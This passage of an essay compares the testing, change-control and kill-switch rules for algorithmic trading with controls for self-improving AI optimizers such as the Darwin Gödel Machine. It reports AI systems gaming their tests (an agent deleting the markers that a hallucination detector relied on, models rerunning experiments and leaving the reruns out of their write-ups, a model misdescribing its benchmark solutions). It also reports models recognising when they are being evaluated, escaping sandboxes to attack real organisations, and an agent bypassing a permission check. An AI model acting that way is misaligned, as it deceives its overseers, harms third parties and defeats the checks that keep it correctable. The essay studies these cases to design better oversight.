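# What controls on self-improving AI programs can learn from the regulation of algorithmic trading

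## Automated trading rules and programs that rewrite themselves

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to place orders in financial markets. These programs now account for most trading, with estimates cited by the LSE (London School of Economics) ranging from 60 to 70 per cent of trades. A faulty program can lose a lot of money before anyone notices, and it can move prices for people unconnected to the firm that runs it. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US prices fell more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered. An automated program had been selling heavily regardless of market conditions, and high-speed trading systems had reacted to it. Regulators in the United States and Europe now require firms to test their programs before release, keep them within fixed limits, monitor them while they run and be able to stop them immediately.

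AI researchers have since built self-improving optimizers, which propose changes to their own programs, score the changed versions and build on those they keep. Like a trading algorithm, an optimizer takes many small actions faster than a person can review them. But a trading algorithm usually stays the same until a programmer changes it, whereas an optimizer that a manager approves on Monday may have replaced itself several times by Friday. The financial controls are detailed and have been used in real markets, with good and bad results, but many of them assume that a person writes each new version of the program. How much of a control an AI developer could use depends largely on how much the control relies on that assumption.

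### How an order reaches the market

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something, often at a stated price or better. A trading venue is an exchange or similar system that matches orders to buy with orders to sell. Venues deal with their members, so most investors go through a broker, a member firm that trades for customers or lets them use its connection. A trading algorithm is a program that sets at least one feature of an order, such as its price, size or timing, by itself. Even a program that only decides when to send the next part of a large purchase counts.

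Suppose a fund manager wants to buy 60,000 shares of a stock trading near $20. One large order would drive the price up, so the manager uses an algorithm to split the purchase into 200 orders of 300 shares and spread them over the day.

Weeks before an algorithm produces an order, the firm tests it apart from its live systems. Conformance testing checks that the algorithm exchanges messages correctly with the venue, and behavioural testing looks for unintended or harmful conduct, including under stress. A manager approves the release, and the firm fixes limits on what the algorithm may do. When the algorithm produces an order, an automatic check called a pre-trade control compares the order with those limits before it can leave for the venue. The control checks whether the price is close to the market's, whether the quantity is plausible, and whether the purchase would exceed the customer's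 credit. If the order breaches a limit, a hard block stops it and the trader cannot override the block, while a soft block shows a warning that the trader can dismiss.

An order that passes goes to the venue, whose software either matches it with a seller's order or leaves it waiting. If it is matched, the venue sends back a report of the trade, and the fund's position, meaning its net holding of that share, grows by 300. Monitoring uses these reports and the firm's own record of the orders it sent. The kill function cancels every waiting order at once, but it doesn't affect the 300 shares the fund now owns. To get rid of those, the fund has to sell them at whatever price it can get.

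Every order needs to pass a check before it reaches the market because algorithms trade too fast to rely on a person watching a screen. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) gave the example of an algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects the fault for two minutes, the algorithm enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight Capital, a US broker, had a similar malfunction in 2012.

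### RTS 6 and the Market Access Rule

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. The United Kingdom kept its own copy when it left the EU. RTS 6 aims to prevent algorithms from behaving in unintended ways, breaking a venue's rules or adding to disorder in a market already under strain. A firm must have a method for developing and testing its algorithms, and a person designated by senior management must authorize each deployment and each substantial update. The firm must also record every material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it. If an optimizer edits itself, it is hard to name the person who made the change.

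Supervisors have been more active than legislators in 2026. The UK government's legislation site lists the articles on testing and deployment as current to 10 February 2026, but it does not include amendments that the Financial Conduct Authority makes under its own powers. On 26 February the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a supervisory briefing for the national authorities that enforce the rules. According to ESMA (2026), those authorities had come to differ in how they handled pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing. The briefing sets out common expectations and has a section on the use of AI. It is not binding and complements the existing requirements.

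The American rule, the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those that let customers use their connection. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, and adopted it that November, with compliance due from July 2011. It was aimed mainly at "naked" access, in which a customer's orders went straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier without being checked first. A broker could be legally responsible for trading that it did not know about and could not stop. The rule requires controls that check each order before it enters the market and reject any that exceeds preset credit or capital thresholds or looks like a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks.

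Much of RTS 6 concerns the algorithm's design, testing and updates, so each time a program rewrites itself, the earlier checks may no longer hold. The American gate applies to orders, whoever or whatever composed them, so a credit check treats a $720 million error the same way whether the faulty code is a year old or a minute old. On this reasoning, gates should carry over to AI more easily than approvals, as long as the program cannot alter the gate.

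### How a program improves itself

"Self-improvement" has a loose everyday sense, and Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, tie it to two properties. The process must run without continuing human annotation or correction, and it must be cumulative, each round feeding on the last. Separate evaluators and other outside components are allowed, provided that the loop itself is automatic. Yang and colleagues also distinguish a model that improves its internal capabilities, chiefly through new training, from an agent that adapts by means of its tools, memory and feedback. (An agent here is a language model wrapped in software that lets it take actions.)

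The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent, is the clearest published example of the loop. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the rewrite was beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice and use tests instead. Because their system writes software and is itself software, a version that scores better on coding tasks should also be better at improving itself, though they acknowledge that this is an assumption. The run begins with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for executing commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each iteration goes as follows.

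1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of all the versions it has kept. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. No agent's chance drops to zero.
2. **Let it edit its own code.** The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature. The system hands that proposal back to it as a programming task, with its own codebase as the thing to modify.
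3. **Test the child.** The new version first attempts 10 coding tasks, to establish that it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repair tasks in real software projects, a child that solves over 40 per cent of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to a total of 200.
4. **Keep or discard it.** A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. The system discards the rest.

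The last step is lenient, because a child version can stay in the archive without outscoring its parent. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the versions at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but later versions surpassed all earlier scores. A trading desk would not keep a losing algorithm on its live systems because its successors might make money, but the archive only stores candidates. Keeping a version and deploying it are separate decisions, and a control can apply to either.

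Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 iterations, producing one new agent each time, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The gains came from changes a competent engineer would try, such as viewing a file by line instead of whole, replacing a particular string instead of overwriting everything, and making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best. Two comparison runs suggest that the loop mattered. In one, the original agent did all the editing, and progress tapered off early. In the other, the system kept only the latest working version, and one bad edit made later improvement harder.

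The loop found real engineering gains, though a good part of what it found on Polyglot seems to have been specific to that benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only slightly above the starting agent's 20.0. The improved code also worked with models it had not evolved with. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting code.

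All these scores are out of date, because the model doing the editing was a 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites the evaluation group METR's measurements of the longest tasks, by human working time, that AI systems complete with 50 per cent reliability. The figure rose from about 40 minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours by spring 2026. The design is still worth studying because it shows clearly which parts were fixed.

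The system could rewrite the software around its underlying language model but not the model itself, which was frozen. It also could not alter the rules for maintaining the archive or selecting parents. Zhang and colleagues leave both restrictions for future work to address, and they expect later systems to rewrite their own training scripts. They ran everything inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits and limited network access, and kept the full line of changes so they could inspect or reverse any of them. They did not release the resulting agents into real development work. They found no harmful behaviour in the coding runs, although in a side experiment one version gamed the test that scored it. They warn that if the evaluator, meaning the tests and scoring code that decide which versions survive, leaves out a property such as safety, the loop could amplify the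 fault from one generation to the next.

### The state of self-improvement in late 2026

AI systems have not yet taken over AI research as a whole. In the most direct recent test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a human method, published in a paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent once Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed training and left out the part that did not count. Fable 5's technique achieved no improvement.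 Two newer models that had probably met the paper in training, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not match the human method either.

The percentages are weak evidence because they come from one task with one human invention to match. What Owen and Bye found in the transcripts is more relevant here. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, though both had noted that this would inflate the result. Sol's write-up omitted the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them in passing. A trading firm's records of its software changes are useful because an identifiable employee answers for them. No employee answers for an optimizer's account of its own changes, and on this evidence somebody else needs to check it.

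Other assessments broadly agree. METR (2026) concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. In October FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies, distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify, on which agents have made progress, from open-ended research, where success is usually not easy to verify.

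Progress is clear on the easy-to-verify side of that line. The company Prime Intellect had agents improve a program that trains a small language model so that it would need fewer training steps. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. No run produced a fundamentally new method, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models by choosing, combining and testing known methods well. Self-directed engineering has also reached live systems. In July, *OpenAI公布GPT-5.6自进化秘籍！翁荔被曝回归* (程, 2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, reported that OpenAI had used GPT-5.6 Sol to optimize its production GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on graphics chips, and had cut serving costs by 20 per cent. Earlier that month, IT之家's *OpenAI称GPT-5.6 Sol可化身研究员，后训练Luna AI模型* (2026) relayed a report that Sol could post-train a smaller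 model, Luna, by itself.

The failures at open-ended research therefore offer only limited reassurance about controls. A self-improving optimizer can work without being a good scientist if it has a score that it can raise by changing code, which is the kind of work current agents do well. People are also doing less of the checking. Clark observes that AI developers increasingly have AI systems write the tests and check the code as well as write it.

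### Carrying the controls across

Others have already looked to trading for lessons about AI. Phil Venables, a security executive who earlier led information security at Goldman Sachs and at Google Cloud, did so in "High Frequency Trading and Lessons for Agentic AI" (May 2026). An essay published by the technology publisher O'Reilly discusses what we can learn about AI in other fields from the computerization of Wall Street, focusing mainly on which companies will benefit.

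In a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) distinguishes AI agents from earlier trading technology by their ability to act autonomously and make their own decisions. In a speech at the same forum, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, urged central banks to adapt quickly to such agents (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). According to a news report carried by Euronext, the Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if AI models go wrong. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. Her colleague Jonathan Hall has since warned that trading agents might collude or magnify price swings (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These proposals concern AI that trades, so their terms need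 to be translated before they can be applied to AI that edits itself.

Trading controls apply unevenly to self-improving programs. In a market, an order never changes the algorithm that sent it. Sending orders and updating software are separate activities with separate controls and, usually, separate staff. A self-improving optimizer acts and updates itself through the same process, so a command that edits a file may be ordinary work or may create the next version of the program, depending on the file. Financial limits also work well partly because orders, positions and capital can all be measured in money, which lets a firm add them up and compare the total with a threshold. There is no comparable unit for access rights or code changes. In the table below, the pairs for position and venue are the weakest.

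| In trading | Nearest counterpart for a self-improving optimizer | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| **Order** | One action with an effect outside the program, such as a command, a network request or the installation of a new version | Close. A gate can block either before it takes effect, but a command has no stated price or quantity to compare with a limit. |
| **Position** | What earlier actions leave behind: access rights, stored passwords, running copies, installed changes | **Weak.** A position has a value in money, and an opposite trade closes it. Access rights do not sum to one figure, and withdrawing them does not undo what the program did with them. |
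| **Strategy** | A version: the code, instructions and tools in use between two changes | Partial. Both are things to test and approve, but a version can write its own successor. |
| **Trading venue** | The environment where actions take effect: a sandbox, a company's servers, the open internet | **Weak.** A venue has an operator, a rulebook and a record of every order it receives. A sandbox can imitate that; the internet has no such operator. |
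| **Capital** | The budget of computing time and money | Partial. Both cap the scale of activity. Capital also absorbs losses, and unspent computing time compensates nobody for harm. |

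## Testing before release

In the EU, RTS 6 requires several tests before a trading algorithm is released. An algorithm can pass one of them and still have a fault that only another would reveal.

### What RTS 6 requires

Conformance testing, under Article 6, is the narrowest of the tests. The firm checks that the algorithm interacts as intended with the venue's matching logic and correctly processes the data the venue sends. Firms run this test when they join a venue, when the venue makes a material change to its systems, and before they deploy or materially update an algorithm. An algorithm whose misplaced decimal point makes it buy ten times too many shares can still pass, because its orders are well formed and the venue can match them.

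Behavioural testing under Article 5(4) is meant to find that kind of mistake. It also covers stressed markets, where the algorithm must keep working effectively and the firm must be able to switch it off if necessary. The European Commission left the choice of tests to the firm, and the article lists outcomes without setting a number of trials or a pass mark. The firm must adapt its tests to the venues and markets where the algorithm will run, so good results in a busy market don't qualify the algorithm for a thinly traded one.

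Article 7 requires the firm to do this testing in an environment that is separate from production and used specifically for development and testing. Production covers traders' hardware and software, order routing, market data, databases, risk controls and the systems that process trades afterwards. A firm may use a test environment that a venue or vendor provides, but it keeps full responsibility for the testing.

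Article 10 requires the firm to check once a year, as part of a self-assessment, that its trading systems and the controls around them can withstand heavier order flow or market stress. The European Commission set the test load at twice the highest number of messages the firm sent and received in the previous six months, and twice its highest trading volume over the same period. A firm whose peak was 3 million messages would test at 6 million. Passing shows that the systems and controls keep working under that load, but does not show whether the orders are sensible.

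### What carries over

Interface checks carry over best from algorithmic trading to self-improving AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, checks that each new version compiles and can still edit code. Such checks need little time or computing power and no human judgement, so a developer can apply them however fast new versions arrive. They should also cover the interfaces that overseers depend on. Each version should still accept a halt command, write its logs in the expected form and send its actions through whatever gate the developer has installed. A version can fail one of these checks even if it solves more coding tasks than its predecessor, and a coding benchmark would not detect the failure.

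Separate environments carry over too. So does the named sign-off, but less easily, because eighty versions in two weeks is nearly six a day, more than a manager could examine properly. The signature makes more sense at deployment than at entry to the archive. RTS 6 gives some support for this, since its sign-off and behavioural-testing rules apply only to algorithms that lead to order execution. However, an archived version is more active than an algorithm that never produces an order, because the optimizer runs it during testing and may run it again as a parent.

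A developer would do better to run the capacity test at the most activity the sandbox permits than at twice the recent peak. Twice the peak is a sensible margin if next month's program works much like last month's. But if a new version makes three attempts at each problem where its parent made one, a kind of change the Darwin Gödel Machine found, its ordinary load may already exceed twice the old peak.

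Behavioural testing is the hardest to carry over from algorithmic trading to self-improving AI. In trading, it assumes that the program does not change in response to the test, but a self-improving optimizer bases nearly all of its changes on test results.

### Optimizing against the test

The clearest published case of a self-improving program defeating its test is in an appendix to the Darwin Gödel Machine paper. Zhang and colleagues tried using the self-improvement loop to reduce hallucination, in which a model asserts things that did not happen. Their detector relied on markers in the agent's output. One version of the agent raised its score by removing the markers, which hid any remaining hallucinations from the detector.

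Putting the evaluator where the program can't edit it is a common response to gaming, but it may not be enough. The marker case shows that a version can fool a detector without altering its code if it controls the evidence the detector reads. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest. That part would have to collect its own evidence, for instance by having the sandbox record every command as it runs. The American pre-trade gate collects its own evidence, since it checks the actual order.

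A search can also inflate a test score without any apparent cheating. Zhang and colleagues found that the Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, while the winner scored 7 points lower on the full benchmark, so almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The full benchmark includes the 50 tasks, so the drop on unfamiliar tasks alone was probably larger. With 50 tasks, chance alone moves a score by 6 or 7 points either way, and a loop that picks the highest scorer from dozens of agents will tend to pick one whose score happened to be high.

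Hidden tests do expose agents that fit the tests used to select them too closely. SWE-bench revealed the weakness of the agent evolved on Polyglot because it had played no part in that agent's evolution. In another run, Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent mainly on Python tasks. It did slightly better on Python, and worse on other languages, than an agent evolved on all the languages. But a hidden test stays useful only while its results don't influence which versions are kept. If the loop keeps the versions that score higher on the secret questions, the versions come to fit those questions even if none has had access to them.

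Developers can close that leak by writing fresh questions for each round, but this makes scores harder to compare. A score of 65 on July's questions may not be better than 62 on June's. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of how safety holds up when systems build on their own changes, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) recommend scoring the same versions under both the old and the new evaluator. If the scores differ, the standard has changed. They also warn that a fixed evaluator with a blind spot favours the same unsafe update every round. The practical answer seems to be two sets of tests, one that changes and guides the search, and one that stays fixed and is never used to guide it.

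In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a short investigation presented as tentative, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of tasks designed to tempt a model to take shortcuts. The model cheated about 10 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for the next-best model. Some of the flagged solutions looked so honest that peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong, but the model had described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code. The grader was right, and a human reader relying on the model's explanation would have overruled it.

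### Many versions, one imperfect test

Suppose that nobody games anything and the test is good. Bad versions will still get past it if the optimizer submits enough of them. Let *p* be the chance that an unsafe version passes. The test stops that version with probability 1 − *p*. If *N* unsafe versions pass or fail independently of one another, the test stops all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one gets through is

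1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If a test misses 1 unsafe version in 100, the chance that at least one of 80 unsafe versions passes is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 versions in one run. If a trading firm submitted one unsafe update a month to the same test, the chance that at least one would pass over a year is about 11 per cent. To reduce the chance for 80 unsafe versions to 5 per cent, the test could miss no more than about 1 in 1,560.

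Most versions in a real run may well be safe, and only the unsafe ones count towards *N*. If one version in ten is unsafe, *N* is 8 and the chance that at least one unsafe version passes falls to about 8 per cent. Reruns raise that chance, because a language model's results vary and a bad version that fails once may pass on a second try. *N* should therefore include every attempt. The harness should keep the count, since an optimizer may leave reruns out of its own record, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Epoch AI's test.

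Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. The versions in an archive are related, so if the test misses a flaw in a parent, it will probably miss the same flaw in its descendants. The table gives illustrative cases, all with 80 unsafe versions.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one passes | Average number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 1% chance | 55% | 0.8 |
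| One run in ten has a blind spot that lets 10% through; the other runs let none through | 10% | 0.8 |
| All 80 share one flaw and pass or fail together, with a 1% chance of passing | 1% | 0.8 |
| Independent, but the chance doubles after every 20 versions, from 1% to 8% | 95% | 3.0 |

Correlation makes failures rarer but larger. In the third row, the developer is safe 99 times in 100, but the other time every version in the archive carries the flaw, including any that the developer might have restored as a backup. The last row doubles *p* because nothing keeps *p* at its starting value when a search learns from its scores. The doubling is only an assumption, and no published figure gives the rate at which *p* rises, but even a slow rise would soon outweigh any reassurance the correlation provides.

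A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent tests that each miss 1 per cent would together cut the 55 per cent to under 1 per cent. If the second test misses half of what the first misses, perhaps because the same team or model wrote both, the figure is still 33 per cent. Reserving the second test for the few versions that somebody wants to deploy also helps, because it keeps *N* small and gives the search less to learn from.

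### Models that recognize a test

A trading algorithm behaves the same in a test as in production unless a programmer has written code to tell the two apart, but a language model can notice the difference without such code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make these models possible to oversee are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of the runs in one test. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

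A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic has tried to determine whether awareness of the test shaped a real choice by examining models' internal activity during audits. Awareness did so in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody knows whether to adjust the test results up or down.

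Evidence conflicts on whether models behave better or worse when told they are being tested. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. A developer who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have greatly underestimated how often it cheated without it.

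In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) reported the opposite bias. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar situations in production. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions. The gaps between test and production behavior were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

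These results may be reconcilable, because the line that peralice added disclosed both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour. A model's knowledge of what graders are looking for may matter more than its knowledge that there are graders. If so, this is a problem for self-improving optimizers, because each parent studies test logs that may reveal what is being graded. The loop is designed to work this way for coding tasks, but a developer who added safety tests would have good reason to keep the logs of those tests from the parent.

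Developers have responded partly by supplementing fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulations of deployment, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before deployment remains necessary, but that control should rest more on staged release, live data and repeated authorization. Hsu and Arnesen now track the gap between tests and production directly. Tracking it is probably the best correction available for a model with many users, but a version that an optimizer wrote ten minutes ago has no production record to compare with its test results.

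### When the test environment is connected to the world

Article 7 keeps a faulty algorithm from sending real orders while it is being tested. AI developers use sandboxes for a similar purpose, but several failed in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that provided the environments, knew about the connection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, added a fourth incident, from January.

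Detection was slow. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's first review of about 141,000 test runs missed the group of transcripts that contained the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

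RTS 6 partly covers this situation, since it lets a firm use a vendor's test environment but keeps the firm fully responsible for the testing. Anthropic took much the same position afterwards and approached the repairs as if it alone were responsible. But Article 7 also counts risk controls as part of the production environment from which testing must be separate, so a test environment may have its own copies of those controls or none. Anthropic ran these exercises without the safeguards that accompany its released models because it wanted to measure what the underlying models could do. When the separation failed, the models were acting on the real world with less protection than released models have. Anthropic now thinks that test environments increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system its models run in.

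Telling the program that its surroundings are simulated proved a poor substitute for actually simulating them. Anthropic first described the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models had reasonably believed the prompt, but it had changed its mind by September. Its researchers replayed the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and edited the transcript to make the surroundings look more clearly real. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence that the surroundings were real was unambiguous.

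The UK AISI also had an incident with Mythos 5, in which the model acted against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the circumstances differed because the testers there had deliberately given the model internet access. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the situation in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the scene as simulated. An optimizer's scoring rule should therefore fail any version that does something harmful in a sandbox, even if that version wrote that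 the sandbox was fake.

The fixes so far are mostly ordinary engineering. Anthropic concluded that checking every path to the internet before a test, and watching the logs while it ran, would have helped to find the problem sooner. The prompts could also have stated which systems were in scope. The UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed its test design. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced in October that the institute could resume most of its work. These measures might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which found a flaw that nobody knew about. Self-improvement makes such flaws harder to guard against, because a sandbox that held the first version of a program may have to hold the eightieth, which could be much better at finding them. The developer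 therefore has to build a sandbox that can hold the most capable version the run might produce.

### Safety from one generation to the next

Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how severely misaligned Mythos 5 could be. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. When it did, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials. If a large laboratory's tests can miss a behaviour that common, they could more easily miss a slow decline across dozens of machine-written versions.

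Gong and colleagues use the term safety-property erosion for such a decline, in which successive updates weaken a constraint that used to hold, even as performance improves. In their example, a coding agent gets past a permission check, earns a high score for finishing the task and stores the workaround as a reusable skill. Later versions inherit the skill without the circumstances that first prompted it.

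To measure erosion, they compare consecutive versions under a reference evaluator and an environment that both stay fixed. If *r*(*t*) is the rate at which version *t* fails a particular safety test, the change from one update is

Δ*r* = *r*(*t* + 1) − *r*(*t*)

and a positive value means that the measured risk has risen. If version 12 fails 4 of 200 permission tests and version 13 fails 10, Δ*r* is 3 percentage points. They would measure each kind of harm separately, because a fall in one can conceal a rise in another.

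Comparing each version only with its parent can miss a gradual rise in the failure rate. With 200 tests and a failure rate near 2 per cent, chance shifts the measured rate by about one percentage point. A true increase of a tenth of a point per version is therefore too small to detect between one version and the next, but it adds up to 8 points after 80 versions. The remedy is to compare each version with the first as well, and to keep the old versions so that new tests can be run on all of them. Gong and colleagues point out that a failure discovered at version 60 may have been present at version 5, before anyone had a test for it.

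Few studies have directly measured how safety behaviour changes over long runs of self-modification. The studies that Gong and colleagues survey show that further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the training material looks harmless. Most of that evidence covers only one or a few updates, so it is unclear whether protections would survive a long and varied series. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be a good system to test because its archive preserves the line of descent, but its published curves track coding ability.

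The closest evidence on how safety changes across versions comes from models that people updated, and it suggests that safety can improve. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took the harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the earlier model. Anthropic also found that the biased reasoning behind the incident had generally declined across its released models since the Claude 4 series, and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison between models is flawed because the newer ones took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Still, it is some evidence that safety need not decay from one version to the next when someone measures it and trains for it, which an optimizer that selects only on coding scores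 does not do.

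## When a changed program must be tested again

A test result applies to the version the firm tested, so after each edit the firm has to decide whether the result still holds. Retesting everything after each small correction would be wasteful, but a firm that never retested would soon be running a program nobody had checked. Change control is the set of rules for which edits need approval, which need new tests and what the firm must write down.

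### Approval and records

Under Article 5 of RTS 6, a designated person must approve any substantial update. The European Commission also requires new tests after substantial changes to the trading system or to its connection with a venue. For each material change, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

The record-keeping rule is broader than the approval rule because it also covers trading software that never produces an order. An AI developer could likewise log every version in the archive, including those nobody plans to deploy.

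Most of this record is easy to keep for a self-improving optimizer. The software that runs the loop can log the time of each edit and store the exact difference between the old and new code, which is more reliable than a programmer's summary. The record can't name the person who made the change, because the optimizer made it. The nearest substitutes are the version of the optimizer that wrote the edit, the model it was running on and the employee who started the run.

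Trading firms already use code that their own staff did not write. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a firm that buys or outsources an algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for it, and must understand and control its design, testing and operation. An AI developer could take the same responsibility for machine-written code. Unlike a supplier, an AI program cannot sign a contract or pay compensation, so the developer has more reason to inspect its code.

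### What counts as a material change

RTS 6 refers to "substantial" changes in some places and "material" ones in others. ESMA takes both to mean any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile or compliance of an algorithm, a trading system or a strategy. It lists six kinds of change after which firms should consider retesting. The list is good practice, not a legal requirement, and ESMA may update the briefing as markets and technology develop. The last column of the table gives the nearest counterparts for a self-improving optimizer.

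| Type of change | ESMA's examples | Counterpart for a self-improving optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Logic or decision rules** | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | The instructions given to the model, or the code that chooses among several attempts |
| **Execution behaviour** | Order types, the slicing of large orders, routing | How the program edits files and runs commands |
| **Scope** | New instruments, venues or asset classes | New kinds of task, new servers, new data |
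| **Risk controls** | Thresholds, kill-switch logic, alert triggers | Time limits, response to a halt command, logging |
| **External dependencies** | A new data feed or supplier, changed access arrangements | A new underlying model or an updated software library |
| **Adaptive capabilities** | Retraining or modifying a machine-learning component | Retraining the model, or changing the rules for selecting parents and keeping versions |

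The improvements the Darwin Gödel Machine found, such as better editing tools and repeated attempts at a problem, fall in the first two rows, so nearly every useful version would be a candidate for retesting.

ESMA's definition covers changes that *may* alter behaviour, so the firm has to judge a change before measuring its effects. A programmer can be fairly sure that renaming a variable does nothing, but it is much harder to be sure about a reworded instruction to a language model, which can affect tasks that the person or program rewording it never considered. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, counts revised instructions and new agent software among the changes that can shift a system's risks. The risks may also change when nobody has edited or retrained the program. The paper gives the example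 of a company that uses AI to rank job applicants, where the personnel department lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through an ordinary settings page.

### The Knight Capital failure

Knight Capital accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's platform and sent smaller "child" orders to outside venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure of 1 August 2012 to a change Knight had made seven years earlier. The document is a settlement order, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

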